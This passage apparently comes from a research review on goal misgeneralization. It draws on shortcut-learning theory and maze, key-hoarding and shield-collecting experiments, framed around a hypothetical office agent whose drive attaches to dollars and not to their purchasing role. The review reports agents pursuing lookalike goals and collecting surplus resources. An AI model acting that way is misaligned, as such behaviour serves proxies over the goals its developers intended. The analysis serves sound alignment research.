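Newer work extends the theory to features that depend on combinations, as role often does. Whether a token buys a server depends on both the token and the seller. The standard example is XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, so neither input is informative alone. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a two-layer ReLU network learns a simple shortcut before an XOR feature. If the shortcut correlates with the label as strongly as possible, it suppresses the XOR feature, even with enough data for the network to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent. The analysis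 covers all of training and does not rely on the kernel approximation. It also shows that the network keeps the shortcut and develops separate parts for the shortcut and the XOR feature.

*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies a similar idea to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. It assumes that the training error is much more sensitive to parameters that handle surface syntax than to those that handle meaning. Syntax then dominates the gradient, and the network learns deeper dependencies much more slowly. This argument is only about speed and doesn't establish whether the network would eventually learn to use meaning.

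Some theoretical work is more hopeful. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) models each training example as a player that can strengthen either a shortcut part of the network or a core part. In their model, the randomness of small batches favours the core feature, while computing each update from all the data at once (the full batch) favours the shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang also trained networks on coloured digits whose colour matched the label 90% of the time. The networks' internal gradients ended up organised by digit with small batches and by colour with the full batch. Accuracy on similar new images was 98.06% with small batches and 97.10% with the full batch.

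This need not contradict LaBonte and Muthukumar, who also assume small batches, because Li and colleagues start from a network that already has a part for each feature, while LaBonte and Muthukumar ask whether the part for the core feature forms at all. The coloured digits also included exceptions that colour could not explain. The office agent had no such exceptions, so LaBonte and Muthukumar's result for the strongest possible correlation is closer to its situation. The choice of optimiser may also matter. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) compares several optimisers and reports that some responses to shortcuts and noise are common to all of them, while others depend on the optimiser.

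### What happens with many currencies

Training the agent with several currencies is the obvious way to break the link between the dollar sign and purchasing power. The following calculation is illustrative and does not come from an experiment.

Suppose sellers accept half of the objects an agent meets in training. These spendable objects are split equally among K currencies, each with its own look. The worthless objects vary in appearance and never look like any of the currencies. The network has to predict whether each object can be spent.

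A detector for one look is right about all the worthless objects and one in K of the spendable ones, so if half the objects are worthless, its accuracy is 1/2 + 1/(2K). A detector for role and a memorised list of all K looks are both always right, but only the role detector would recognise a new currency with a different look.

| What the network detects | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 10 | Currency K+1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
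| One look | 100% | 75% | 55% | Missed |
| Any of the K looks, from a memorised list | 100% | 100% | 100% | Missed |
| Role | 100% | 100% | 100% | Recognised |

With ten currencies, a dollar detector does little better than chance. Gradient starvation does not keep the network reliant on it either, because objects that look like euros contain no dollar sign. The network keeps misclassifying them, so they continue to contribute a strong gradient.

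But the network can fix these mistakes by learning more looks, one at a time. A network that detects m of the K looks is right 1/2 + m/(2K) of the time, so with ten currencies each new look adds five percentage points. Once it detects all K, it makes no more mistakes in training, and little gradient remains for learning role.

Kasetty and colleagues' theory gives a way to compare these rules. Suppose, again only for illustration, that describing a look takes 20 bits and describing role takes 500. With ten currencies, a rule that detects only one look takes 20 bits, plus about 0.95 bits per object to correct its mistakes. The full list takes 200 bits, so it becomes the shorter description after about 190 objects. It then stays shorter than role however many more objects the agent sees, because neither rule makes mistakes that need correcting. Role becomes shorter than the list only with more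 than 25 currencies. A network that already had a concept of money from earlier training might need far fewer than 500 bits to pick out role, and would then switch to it sooner.

Variety also helps role because role is present in every spendable object, while each look is present in only one in K. If frequent features suppress the learning of rare ones, as Tachet and colleagues found, a network that begins to learn role early may never finish learning the list of looks. Which rule the network learns then depends on whether role's higher frequency makes up for its lower availability.

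The currencies also need to be reasonably balanced. If dollars make up a share p of the spendable objects, a dollar detector is right 1/2 + p/2 of the time. If dollars make up 90% and nine other currencies share the rest, the detector is right 95% of the time. Shah and colleagues' networks relied on a simple feature that was also 95% accurate and ignored features that were 100% accurate. Adding nine rare currencies to an agent's training might therefore barely change its drive.

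A network could also learn something between the list and the role, such as a display format. If every currency in training appears as a number beside a short code, that format is always a correct guide, and it is simpler to describe than ten separate appearances. An agent whose drive attached to the format would pursue a new token displayed the same way, but also loyalty points that nobody accepts. If the worthless objects all resembled one another, the network could instead learn to reject that appearance and accept everything else. It would then accept the new token without having learned anything about its role.

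Training on varied objects therefore rules out a shortcut based on a single look, but the network could still learn a list of looks instead of the role the objects share. To rule out the list, training would also need objects that look the same but differ in role, such as defunct accounts or old banknotes alongside valid ones. No rule based only on look could get both the valid and the invalid ones right. Experiments that train agents on varied objects can test how much of this is needed in practice.

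### What "available" means for role

So far, "availability" has referred to features that a network can extract from its current input. But what a token can buy may have been visible only during a purchase many steps earlier.

If the agent has never seen anyone spend the token or read anything about it, the token's role isn't available to the agent, so a fair test must first give it some evidence of what the token buys.

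If the agent did see a purchase, then to use role it must remember the purchase, connect it to the token now on the screen, and infer that other sellers will probably accept the token too. This resembles nesting because the network needs several operations to recover the feature. But the nested features in Hermann and colleagues' experiments were always present in the input, whereas the agent has to remember the purchase. The availability of role therefore depends on the agent's memory and how long ago the purchase was, as well as on the network's design.

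No experiment described so far measures this directly. The closest evidence is in Lampinen, Chan and Hermann's *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). They trained networks to identify several features of an input through separate outputs, so the features did not compete to predict one label. They then measured how much of the variation in the networks' internal activity each feature explained. Simple features usually explained more than complex ones, even when the network identified both perfectly.

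Transformers trained on strings of letters showed the same pattern near their output, where exact matches explained more variation than complicated combinations did. For nested brackets, the type of the first bracket explained more variation near the output than features of the nesting structure did, but the depth of nesting explained the most in the part of the network that reads the string. For pictures of three objects, networks represented the properties of a single object more strongly than whether two objects matched, but this difference had nearly disappeared by the last layer before the output. So relations are often less prominent than simple properties, though not in every part of a network.

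Learning order mattered too. When Lampinen and colleagues taught a network the difficult feature first, the gap between the difficult and easy features narrowed, although the easy one still explained more variance. This order may favor role in an agent built on a language model, because the model has learned about money before the agent's first errand. Hermann and colleagues also note that earlier training on ImageNet can change how available features are in later training.

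Researchers could measure how available each feature is to a particular agent before they train it on paid errands. Following Hermann and Lampinen, they could record the agent's internal activity as it views balances in many currencies, some of which it has just seen a seller accept or refuse. They could then test how well a linear classifier can identify, from this activity, the currency's symbol and whether sellers accept it. Each symbol would have to appear in both accepted and refused cases, or the classifier could predict acceptance from the symbol.

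Lim and colleagues offer another measure of availability, which compares a set of labels with the directions in which the network learns fastest. In pretrained networks further trained on Waterbirds and on photographs of faces, the shortcut labels scored higher than the correct ones. They warn that the measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is also present.

If acceptance were as easy to recover as the symbol, step 4 would fail for that agent. Finding that acceptance was harder to recover would be more difficult to interpret, because Lampinen and colleagues' networks computed some features perfectly while representing them only weakly.

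## Do trained agents pursue the look of their goal object?

A classifier only has to name what is in a picture, but an agent has to travel to an object or work for it, so its behaviour also shows what it pursues. In the simplest tests, researchers train an agent to reach a coloured shape in a maze, then offer it one object with the same colour and another with the same shape.

### A yellow gem or a red line

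Langosco and colleagues ran the first of these tests alongside their coin experiment. Their agent steered a mouse through computer-generated mazes and earned a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line. The line's position varied, so the agent could not succeed by always heading for the same place. After training, it entered new mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the only route to the gem led through the red line.

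Pursuing "yellow" and pursuing "line" had earned the same rewards, so either choice would have been consistent with the agent's training. The experiment is therefore a fair model of how a drive attaches to something when the reward doesn't determine what, as with the office agent's dollars.

But the agent may hardly have seen the shapes. The game draws its mazes at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks them to 64 by 64 before the agent receives them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, checked a sample of 100 shrunken mazes. The line had vanished in about half of them, and the gem in about a fifth. The objects that remained were one to four pixels, which is enough to show a colour but hardly a shape. In many trials, then, the agent could see only the gem, so it was not choosing between a gem and a line.

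### The same training, a hundred times over

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built smaller mazes in which both shapes stayed visible and the colours were pure. The mazes had no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training an agent now took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could repeat the training many times and change only the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting parameters and the mazes it trains in.

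They also measured how often an agent touches an object by accident. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object in about 20% of mazes. An agent that reaches its preferred object first 80% of the time therefore shows as strong a preference as this test can detect.

Most of the first 100 agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, although several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. If the agents had been pursuing only yellow, they should have chosen a green line no more often than a red one.

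The way a computer stores colour explains this. The network receives each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has the highest value in the red and green grids and zero in the blue one, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid alone. A green line looks exactly like the training line in the green grid, but on a black background it disappears from the red grid, leaving only the gem. Chance largely determines which grid an agent learns to use.

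To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two, and many had no strong preference. Agents that preferred the green line to the red line usually also preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as expected if the grid explains the original result. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second.

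The rest of the variation has no agreed explanation. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as though it went by shape first and colour second. Another result is even harder to explain. The researchers trained 100 agents on a red line against black, which is visible only in the red grid, and expected no ambiguity. The agents again split about evenly when offered a yellow line and a red gem, both of which are visible in that grid.

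An agent's drive can therefore attach to a feature that people would not think of. Someone watching the first agent would say that it likes yellow things and wrongly predict that no green line could attract it. Language models also receive their input in a form unfamiliar to people, as a sequence of numbered word fragments. A token whose name and format looked nothing like dollars to a person might still share some of the fragments used to represent dollars.

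### How much depends on the random seed

The green-line test also shows that an attachment can vary between agents with the same architecture, reward and training procedure. Their ordinary performance doesn't reveal this, because all of them reach the yellow line. Classifiers can vary in the same way. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) trained 15 copies of an image network from different seeds. The copies were almost equally accurate, but differed in how often they matched objects by shape instead of colour, with an average of 63% and a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. A copy's accuracy barely predicted its preference.

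Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for rarer differences by training 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating the maze well. Another performed worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

One case in 512 is too few to show how common such agents are, and the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 100. The researchers also checked 22 measurements for each agent, so some agents were bound to look odd by chance. They dismiss one agent's circular preferences as almost certainly a statistical accident. The wide split over the green line is much stronger evidence because it involves many agents. If drives for resources vary in the same way, a developer who trains the office agent twice might get one agent that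 ignores the token and another that collects it.

### Preferences among 24 objects

In May 2026 another group published a much larger maze study, with 298 agents. They trained each agent to reach one object, such as a red cross, or first one object and then another. Some mazes also contained a second object as a distractor. The training objects were black, blue or red crosses, pluses, diamonds or rings. The tests added the color green and two shapes, circles and hollow diamonds, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent faced every pair and could reach either object or neither.

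The agents had fairly coherent preferences, even among objects they had not encountered in training. An agent with incoherent preferences might, for example, prefer crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. To test for coherence, the researchers gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds that the agent chooses the higher-scoring object. Leaving out near ties, scores based on three quarters of an agent's object pairs correctly predicted which object it preferred in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

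Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the original yellow-line result. Some shapes and colours also had more influence than others. An agent trained on a red cross went for crosses much more than for red things, while an agent trained on a red diamond went for red things and only weakly for diamonds. Black had the least influence of any colour. The maze walls were also black, so black objects did not stand out, and agents trained on them went by shape.

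### Predicting preferences from training

The 2026 researchers then tried to predict what an agent would pursue from its training alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with a model that has ten adjustable weights, and simulates how training would change them. It works as follows:

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and a 0 everywhere else.
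2. Give the agent ten weights, w. The value it places on an object is v = φ · Sw, where S is a table of numbers that all the agents share. S controls how quickly each feature gains value and how much of that value spills over to other features.
3. Convert values into choices. Reaching nothing has a value of 0, so the agent reaches an object on its own with probability p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ). With two objects, the chance of reaching each one is proportional to its eᵛ, and the chance of reaching neither is proportional to 1.
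4. Simulate training by repeatedly changing w to increase the agent's chance of reaching the rewarded object. A second term, with strength τ, favours keeping some randomness in its behaviour.
5. If there is a second stage of training, start it with the weights left by the first.
6. Compare the predicted choices with the real ones, and adjust S, τ and the starting weight until they agree as well as possible across all the agents.

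For an agent that trains on one object without a distractor, each change to the weights in step 4 is proportional to

(1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped. The direction of the change, Sᵀφ, depends only on the features of the rewarded object. Its size falls to zero when v reaches 1/τ. Training therefore raises the object's value to 1/τ and stops there.

If the weights start at zero, they finish as some multiple of Sᵀφ. The value of any other object, φ′, is then

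v(φ′) = (1/τ) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ)

The fraction measures how similar the new object is to the rewarded one, divided by how similar the rewarded object is to itself. The similarities come from SSᵀ, a table with an entry for every pair of features. These are the fitted entries for two colours and two shapes:

| | Red | Blue | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.516 | −0.477 | −0.414 | 0.449 |
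| Blue | −0.477 | 4.838 | −0.125 | 0.331 |
| Cross | −0.414 | −0.125 | 8.882 | −1.456 |
| Ring | 0.449 | 0.331 | −1.456 | 6.141 |

The entry for a feature with itself measures how strongly that feature carries value over to new objects. The cross has the largest such entry in the full table. The other entries measure how training on one feature changes the value of another. For example, training on a cross slightly lowers the value of rings.

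### From a red cross to a blue ring

Suppose an agent trains on a red cross, starting from weights of zero. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the four entries that pair a feature of the first with a feature of the second. The similarity of a red cross to itself is 4.516 + 8.882 − 0.414 − 0.414 = 12.570.

For a blue cross, the four entries are −0.477 (blue with red), −0.125 (blue with cross), −0.414 (cross with red) and 8.882 (cross with cross). They add up to 7.866, or about 0.63 of the red cross's value of 12.570. A red ring's value is 3.095, or about 0.25 of the red cross's, and a blue ring's is −1.609, or about −0.13 of the red cross's.

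The model predicts that an agent will reach an object with a value near zero about half the time, because reaching nothing also has a value of zero. The real agents reached such objects less often, and the best-fitting starting weight was −0.372 instead of zero. The next table uses the fitted numbers to give the predicted chance of reaching each object on its own, for both starting weights. It includes a green circle because no agent trained on anything green or circular.

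| Object | Shared with the red cross | Value relative to the red cross, from zero | Chance of reaching it, from zero | Chance of reaching it, from the fitted start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Both features | 1.00 | 81% | 81% |
| Blue cross | Shape | 0.63 | 71% | 64% |
| Red ring | Colour | 0.25 | 59% | 21% |
| Blue ring | Neither | −0.13 | 45% | 10% |
| Green circle | Neither | −0.05 | 48% | 13% |

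The last two rows correspond to step 6 of the argument, in which a new currency lacks the familiar appearance and the agent does not pursue it. In the model with the fitted start, the agent has a 14% chance of reaching a green circle before any training. After training on the red cross, the chance is 13%, so the agent has learned to pursue something, but it is about as likely to reach the green circle as before.

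The rows in between matter just as much for the token, because an object that shares one feature with the red cross inherits part of its value, and how much depends on the feature. So a new currency might trigger only part of the drive. A token with a dollar sign and an unfamiliar name might trigger much more of it than one with a familiar name and a new symbol, or much less. The prediction in step 6 is strongest for a currency that shares no visible features with the old one, but few currencies are that unusual, since most have a number, a short code and a label such as "balance".

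These figures describe the average agent better than any particular one. The researchers scored the model by how far its predictions were from the agents' actual choices, where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.368. It scored 0.153 on training sequences it had not been fitted to. Fitting a separate value for every object and every agent would have given 0.092, so the model captures most of what a fixed set of values could. It picked the preferred object in 88% of clear cases, or 79% after the researchers removed the possibility of reaching neither. They trained only one agent per training sequence, so given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, some of the remaining error is probably due to the random seed.

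### What a second stage of training leaves behind

An office agent might handle dollars for months and then move to a platform with its own token. If its developers keep training it there, does the old drive disappear?

Agents in the 2026 mazes mostly kept their early preferences when they were later trained on a different object. One agent, trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, gained a preference for crosses but kept strong preferences for blue things and diamonds. For the other agents trained in two stages, features that occurred only in the first stage also remained much more attractive than they were to agents never trained on them.

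The formula shows why. Suppose an agent starts from weights of zero and trains on a red cross, then on a blue ring. The second stage moves the weights only along the direction for blue rings. Blue rings and red crosses have a similarity of only −1.609, so the red cross keeps about 84% of its first-stage value. The agent is not penalized for valuing red crosses in the second stage, because its mazes contain none.

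By contrast, how much Park and colleagues' classifiers relied on texture depended mainly on the last pass through the data. They changed because their later data contained the same textures as the earlier data and made those textures much better predictors of the label. The maze agents received no new evidence about the old object. Training on tokens alone would therefore probably leave a drive for dollars in place. To weaken it, developers would need to include dollars in the later training and make collecting them lower the agent's reward.

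The result was different when the two objects had a feature in common. An agent trained first on one red object and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Its earlier preference for red already led it to the cross, so the second round of training taught it little about the shape. This resembles gradient starvation and what psychologists call blocking, in which an animal that already expects food when a light comes on learns little about a tone added to the light.

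We can use the fitted table again to compare an agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring with one trained only on the red ring, both starting from weights of zero. A blue ring ends up with 0.29 of the trained object's value for the first agent and 0.56 for the second, while a red plus ends up with 0.58 for the first and 0.38 for the second. Training on two red objects in a row made redness more important and the second object's shape less important.

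If an agent's second currency had the same display format as its first, training on both might therefore strengthen the drive's attachment to the format. The calculation with many currencies raised the same risk, and here it appears in the fitted behaviour of real agents, though only for colours and shapes.

Training on more distinct features made the agents pursue more of the test objects, although on average they still tended to leave an object alone. The order of the stages had only a modest effect. A version of the model that treated the stages as simultaneous did almost as well as the full one, while a version that used only the last stage did much worse. Knowing everything an agent has trained on therefore helps most in predicting what it pursues, and knowing the order helps somewhat less.

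### Why colour wins in one maze and shape in another

The 2026 researchers attribute the preference for shape to convolutional networks, and note that Ritter and colleagues found the same preference in image classifiers. But architecture cannot be the whole reason, because the agents that chose the yellow gem were also convolutional networks.

The mix of training tasks can determine whether an agent pursues an object's colour or its shape. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) trained an agent in a simulated room to read a word and bump into the object it described. An invented word such as "dax" always went with a black pencil, and nothing else in training was black or a pencil. The researchers then gave the agent the word "dax" and a choice between a blue pencil and a black fork. The agent chose by colour when its other training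 words were eight colour words, and also when they were eight colour words and eight shape words. It chose by shape only after learning twenty shape words and no colour words.

Hill and colleagues suggest that colour won the balanced contest because it is present in the numbers for each pixel, whereas the network must work out shape from many pixels. Step 3 relies on this difference in availability. The experiment also shows that training can overcome the difference, and that an agent's other lessons affect how it interprets a new word. Similarly, an office agent that also sorts invoices by currency symbol might pay more attention to symbols when it earns money.

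The training mix does not explain the 2026 result, though, because many of those agents trained on a single object. A more likely explanation is that the shapes were easy to see. Each object filled a square of 16 by 16 pixels, and the first layer of the network moved across the picture in steps of four pixels, so a cross produced the same pattern in that layer's output wherever it was in the maze. In the original yellow-line mazes, the whole object was at most a few pixels. This explanation fits Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes less well, because their shapes were visible and many agents still went by colour. Their two shapes may have been less distinct than a cross and a ring, but nobody has tested that.

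These studies suggest that image resolution, wall colour and the agent's other tasks all change which feature is easiest to extract, so the disagreement is less of a problem for step 3 than it first appears. But the explanations came after the results. No one in these studies measured how available colour and shape were to the untrained network and then correctly predicted which the agent would pursue, as Hermann and Lampinen did for classifiers.

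### How many exceptions training needs

In all these mazes, the two features of the rewarded object always appeared together during training. Real training would usually include some exceptions, such as a dollar account that no seller accepts. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how many exceptions an agent needs.

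Their mouse earned a reward for reaching cheese, which usually lay on a dish, so an agent that went to the dish would succeed in most mazes. With ordinary training, the agent learned to go to the cheese once the cheese and dish were in different places in about 1% of mazes. When the cheese usually lay in a particular corner, the agent stopped relying on the corner only once the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of mazes.

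Rare exceptions can fail to correct an agent because ignoring them loses little reward. Suppose the rewards in each maze add up to at most 1. An agent that always goes to the dish then loses at most 1 in each maze where the cheese is elsewhere, so if such mazes make up a share α of training, its average loss is at most α. Training that stops within some small distance ε of the best possible average can therefore stop at a dish-seeking agent whenever α is no larger than ε. Similarly, if one errand in a thousand involved a defunct dollar account, an agent whose drive responded only to the dollar sign would lose at most a thousandth of the available reward.

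Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave rare exceptions more weight by choosing training mazes by regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have gotten. An agent that goes to the corner has high regret exactly in the mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so the method trains it on those mazes more often. Exceptions in 1% of mazes were then enough to break the agent's reliance on the corner. Their most advanced version estimated regret using the true best score for each maze, which developers seldom know for real office work. The method also must encounter an exception before it can repeat it, unless it can create new ones.

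### Objects with nothing to buy

None of these objects has a role like money's. An agent cannot exchange a red cross for anything or use a yellow gem to open a door. The agents chose between colour and shape, or between one visible object and another, so the results from these mazes cannot show whether an agent would follow appearance or role when the two conflict.

The maze agents were also rewarded for reaching the object itself. The office agent's dollars led to reward only later, through the freight or servers it bought with them, so its training contained information about what dollars do. The maze agents' training contained no such information about their object, so apart from some way of searching the maze, they could only have learned to pursue the object's look.

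Even if the objects had been useful, most of these agents would have had trouble learning that they were. The agents in the yellow-line mazes had no memory, so they chose each move from the current picture alone, and the 2026 agents were built the same way. Such a network could not connect an object with a use that appeared several moves later. All the agents were also small networks that began with random parameters, unlike an agent built on a language model.

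The mazes do give good evidence for step 2, which says that some feature of an object comes to trigger its pursuit. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes part of the mechanism in one agent, which went to cheese or to the top-right corner, depending on the maze. Eleven of the 128 channels about halfway through its network tracked the cheese's location. Replacing the activity in those channels with activity from another maze changed the agent's behaviour if the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, but made little difference if it was in the same place.

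That agent pursued a place as well as an object, which counts against the assumption in step 5 that a drive attaches to only one thing. Researchers could also use the same technique on the office agent, looking for the part of its network that becomes active before it runs an unnecessary errand. They could then show the agent a token that sellers accept and a dollar account that they refuse, and see which one activates that part.

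## Does a drive for a useful object track its usefulness?

The red crosses and yellow gems had no use, so an agent could learn to pursue only their appearance. A key is more like a dollar, because it leads to reward only through what it opens. Researchers have trained agents in games with keys and shields, then changed the games so that the agents needed fewer of them.

### Keys without chests

In Keys and Chests, a game built by Langosco and colleagues, an agent controls a mouse that moves through a maze and picks up every key it touches. If the mouse reaches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent earns a reward only for opening chests. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test mazes the ratio was reversed, so half the keys were surplus.

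The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. This is good evidence for step 1, because the agent collected more of a resource than the task needed, even though keys had never directly earned it a reward.

Hoarding carried only a small penalty for the agent. The training algorithm discounted rewards by 0.1% for each step of delay, so a 50-step detour would lower the value of the next chest by only about 5%. Unless the agent ran out of time, even training that included some surplus keys would have only weakly discouraged collecting them.

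The surplus keys don't show whether the drive attached to things that look like keys or to things that open chests. A surplus key looks like a key and would open another chest if the maze had one, so either drive would lead the agent to it.

The game showed the keys that the agent was carrying as icons in the top right corner of the picture. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect these icons, leaving the remaining chests closed. An icon looks like a key, but the agent can't pick it up and gains nothing by reaching it. So looking like a key was sometimes enough to make the agent pursue something, as step 5 predicts.

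This is limited evidence, because Langosco and colleagues did not report how often the behaviour occurred or change the icons to see whether it stopped. The agent may also have had few chances to learn to ignore the icons, since when chests were plentiful it presumably used most keys soon after finding them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues later rebuilt the game in a form that removes the confusion. Their network receives the maze as layers of zeros and ones, with loose keys and carried keys in separate layers. Agents that trained almost entirely on mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests still carried too many keys in mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests. Hoarding therefore doesn't depend on a misleading display, though chasing icons probably does. Similarly, the office agent might gather surplus dollars on any platform, but chase a defunct account's balance only where the page shows it like a valid one.

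### Shields without monsters

In the monster gridworld from *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 point each time a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The agent can carry up to ten shields. Monsters chase it and sometimes move twice in a turn, so it can't simply outrun them. The best strategy is to concentrate on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone.

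The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, using ten random seeds for each length. They dropped the best and worst seed for each length and tested the other eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, but later in a long episode a trained agent has often destroyed them all.

The 25-step agents kept collecting shields after that, and finished with more shields and fewer apples than the 200-step agents. They still collected some apples, so their behaviour lay between the intended goal and always preferring shields. The 100-step agents behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random.

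The 25-step agents got some relevant information in training, since they earned points for apples and never for picking up a shield. But always preferring shields would have scored well in their short episodes, so training did little to discourage it.

These agents may have collected shields because they expected monsters to return, rather than because they valued the look of a shield. They had almost no experience of a grid without monsters, so they had little evidence about whether monsters come back, and stocking up would be sensible if they did. In Ngo and colleagues' terms, the fault could lie in what the agent predicts, not in what it values. To test which explanation is right, researchers could add a decoy that looks like a shield but gives no protection, or a new object that protects the agent but looks different.

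### Which kind of variety corrects a drive

The longer episodes helped because they included situations where shields were useless. Other kinds of variety can leave a mistaken goal intact. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels with different obstacles and enemies, but the agents still learned to run to the right-hand end because the coin was always there.

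When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it, and placing it at random in more levels raised that likelihood further. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to reach it anywhere in the level.

These figures don't give a general rule for how much variety is enough. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region in one corner of a maze, the agent kept heading for the corner until that region was quite large. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, agents trained in the ordinary way needed about as many exceptions to stop hoarding keys as to stop relying on the corner. They needed far fewer to stop relying on the dish, even though the researchers had repeated the dish in six layers of the input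 to make agents more likely to use it.

It can also be hard to check whether training has corrected an agent. Each coin agent had an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Without random placement of the coin, the critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. But when Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the actor went through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. A developer who looked only at the critic would have expected the actor to stop there. High value estimates for dollar balances would likewise be weak evidence about which balances the office agent will work for.

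### Searching for situations where the agent goes wrong

Developers may not know in advance which exceptions their training lacks. The regret-based training of Abdel Sadek and colleagues searches for them. Its objective, minimax regret, judges an agent by its worst situation instead of its average one. An adversary chooses mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, and the agent learns to close the gap:

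1. Generate new mazes from the ordinary training mix, run the agent in them without training it, and estimate its regret in each.
2. Keep the mazes with the highest regret in a store of 4,096.
3. In other rounds, draw mazes from the store, train the agent on them and update the estimates.
4. In a more advanced version called ACCEL, make small edits to those mazes, such as moving a wall or a key, and keep any edited maze in which the agent has high regret.

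For an agent that hoards keys, the store should fill up with mazes that have many keys and few chests.

The researchers prove that an agent which fully solves this problem can't keep a mistaken goal that loses it much reward. If the agent can see everything relevant about a maze, one policy can be optimal in every maze, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent within a small distance ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every maze the adversary could have chosen, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

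In practice, the results depended on how well the method estimated the best possible score. When the researchers supplied the exact best score, ACCEL was robust in all three games, even when only one training maze in 100,000 was an exception. For Keys and Chests, they computed that score by checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests.

The alternative was to use the agent's best score so far in a maze. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse on Keys and Chests than ordinary training. If an agent has never opened more than one chest in a maze where it could open three, and it opens one again, its estimated regret is zero and the method has no reason to repeat the maze. A hoarding agent's mistake can go undetected in this way, because the agent seldom scores well enough to show that a higher score was possible.

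For the office agent, an edit might create an exception by closing a dollar account but leaving its balance on the page. Developers would also need a reward that stays reliable in such cases.

The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose two accounts show the same dollar balance, sellers accept only one of them, and the agent can't tell which until it tries to pay. No policy can always choose the right account first, so some regret is unavoidable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the agent may then have little incentive to improve in situations where its regret is already below that unavoidable level.

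### What an agent can learn by acting

Unlike a classifier, an agent can discover that a lookalike is useless by trying to use it. If it carries a toy key to a chest, the chest stays shut, which can count as evidence against the drive that led the agent to the toy. In the calculation with many currencies, a memorised list of looks failed specifically on worthless lookalikes.

This advantage depends on training that includes counterfeits, and on the agent learning from the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order and trained alongside a partner who knew the order. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following it and losing points, although its input included its past rewards. Following the original partner had worked in training, so the agent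 had learned to copy its partner but not to stop when copying lost it points.

An agent that keeps training can recover, but perhaps only after doing damage. In another experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent earned points for chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. As it became more skilled, it usually chopped down every tree. It then earned almost nothing for a long time before learning to leave some standing. When the researchers made regrowth impossible once all the trees were gone, the agent never recovered.

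An agent's habits can also remove the experiences that would correct it. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. In one of their examples, an agent starts at the left end of a corridor, collects a key nearby and then opens a door at the right end. The current observation doesn't show whether the agent has the key, so in principle it must remember. But once it always takes the same route, it always has the key by the time it nears the door, so it can rely on its location alone.

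The researchers tested this by starting the agent near the door without a key. Agents trained with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from the agent's recent behaviour, got better at this test at first, then worse as they settled into their usual route. Agents trained with DQN, which also reuses older experience, continued to do well. In a different maze, replacing 20% of a PPO agent's moves with random ones prevented the decline, but random moves were not enough in the key corridor.

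So developers may not break the link between the dollar sign and purchasing power just by including other currencies in the office agent's training environment. If the agent settles early on earning and spending dollars, it will rarely see anything else used to buy things, even if every seller would also accept tokens. Its own behaviour would then maintain the link.

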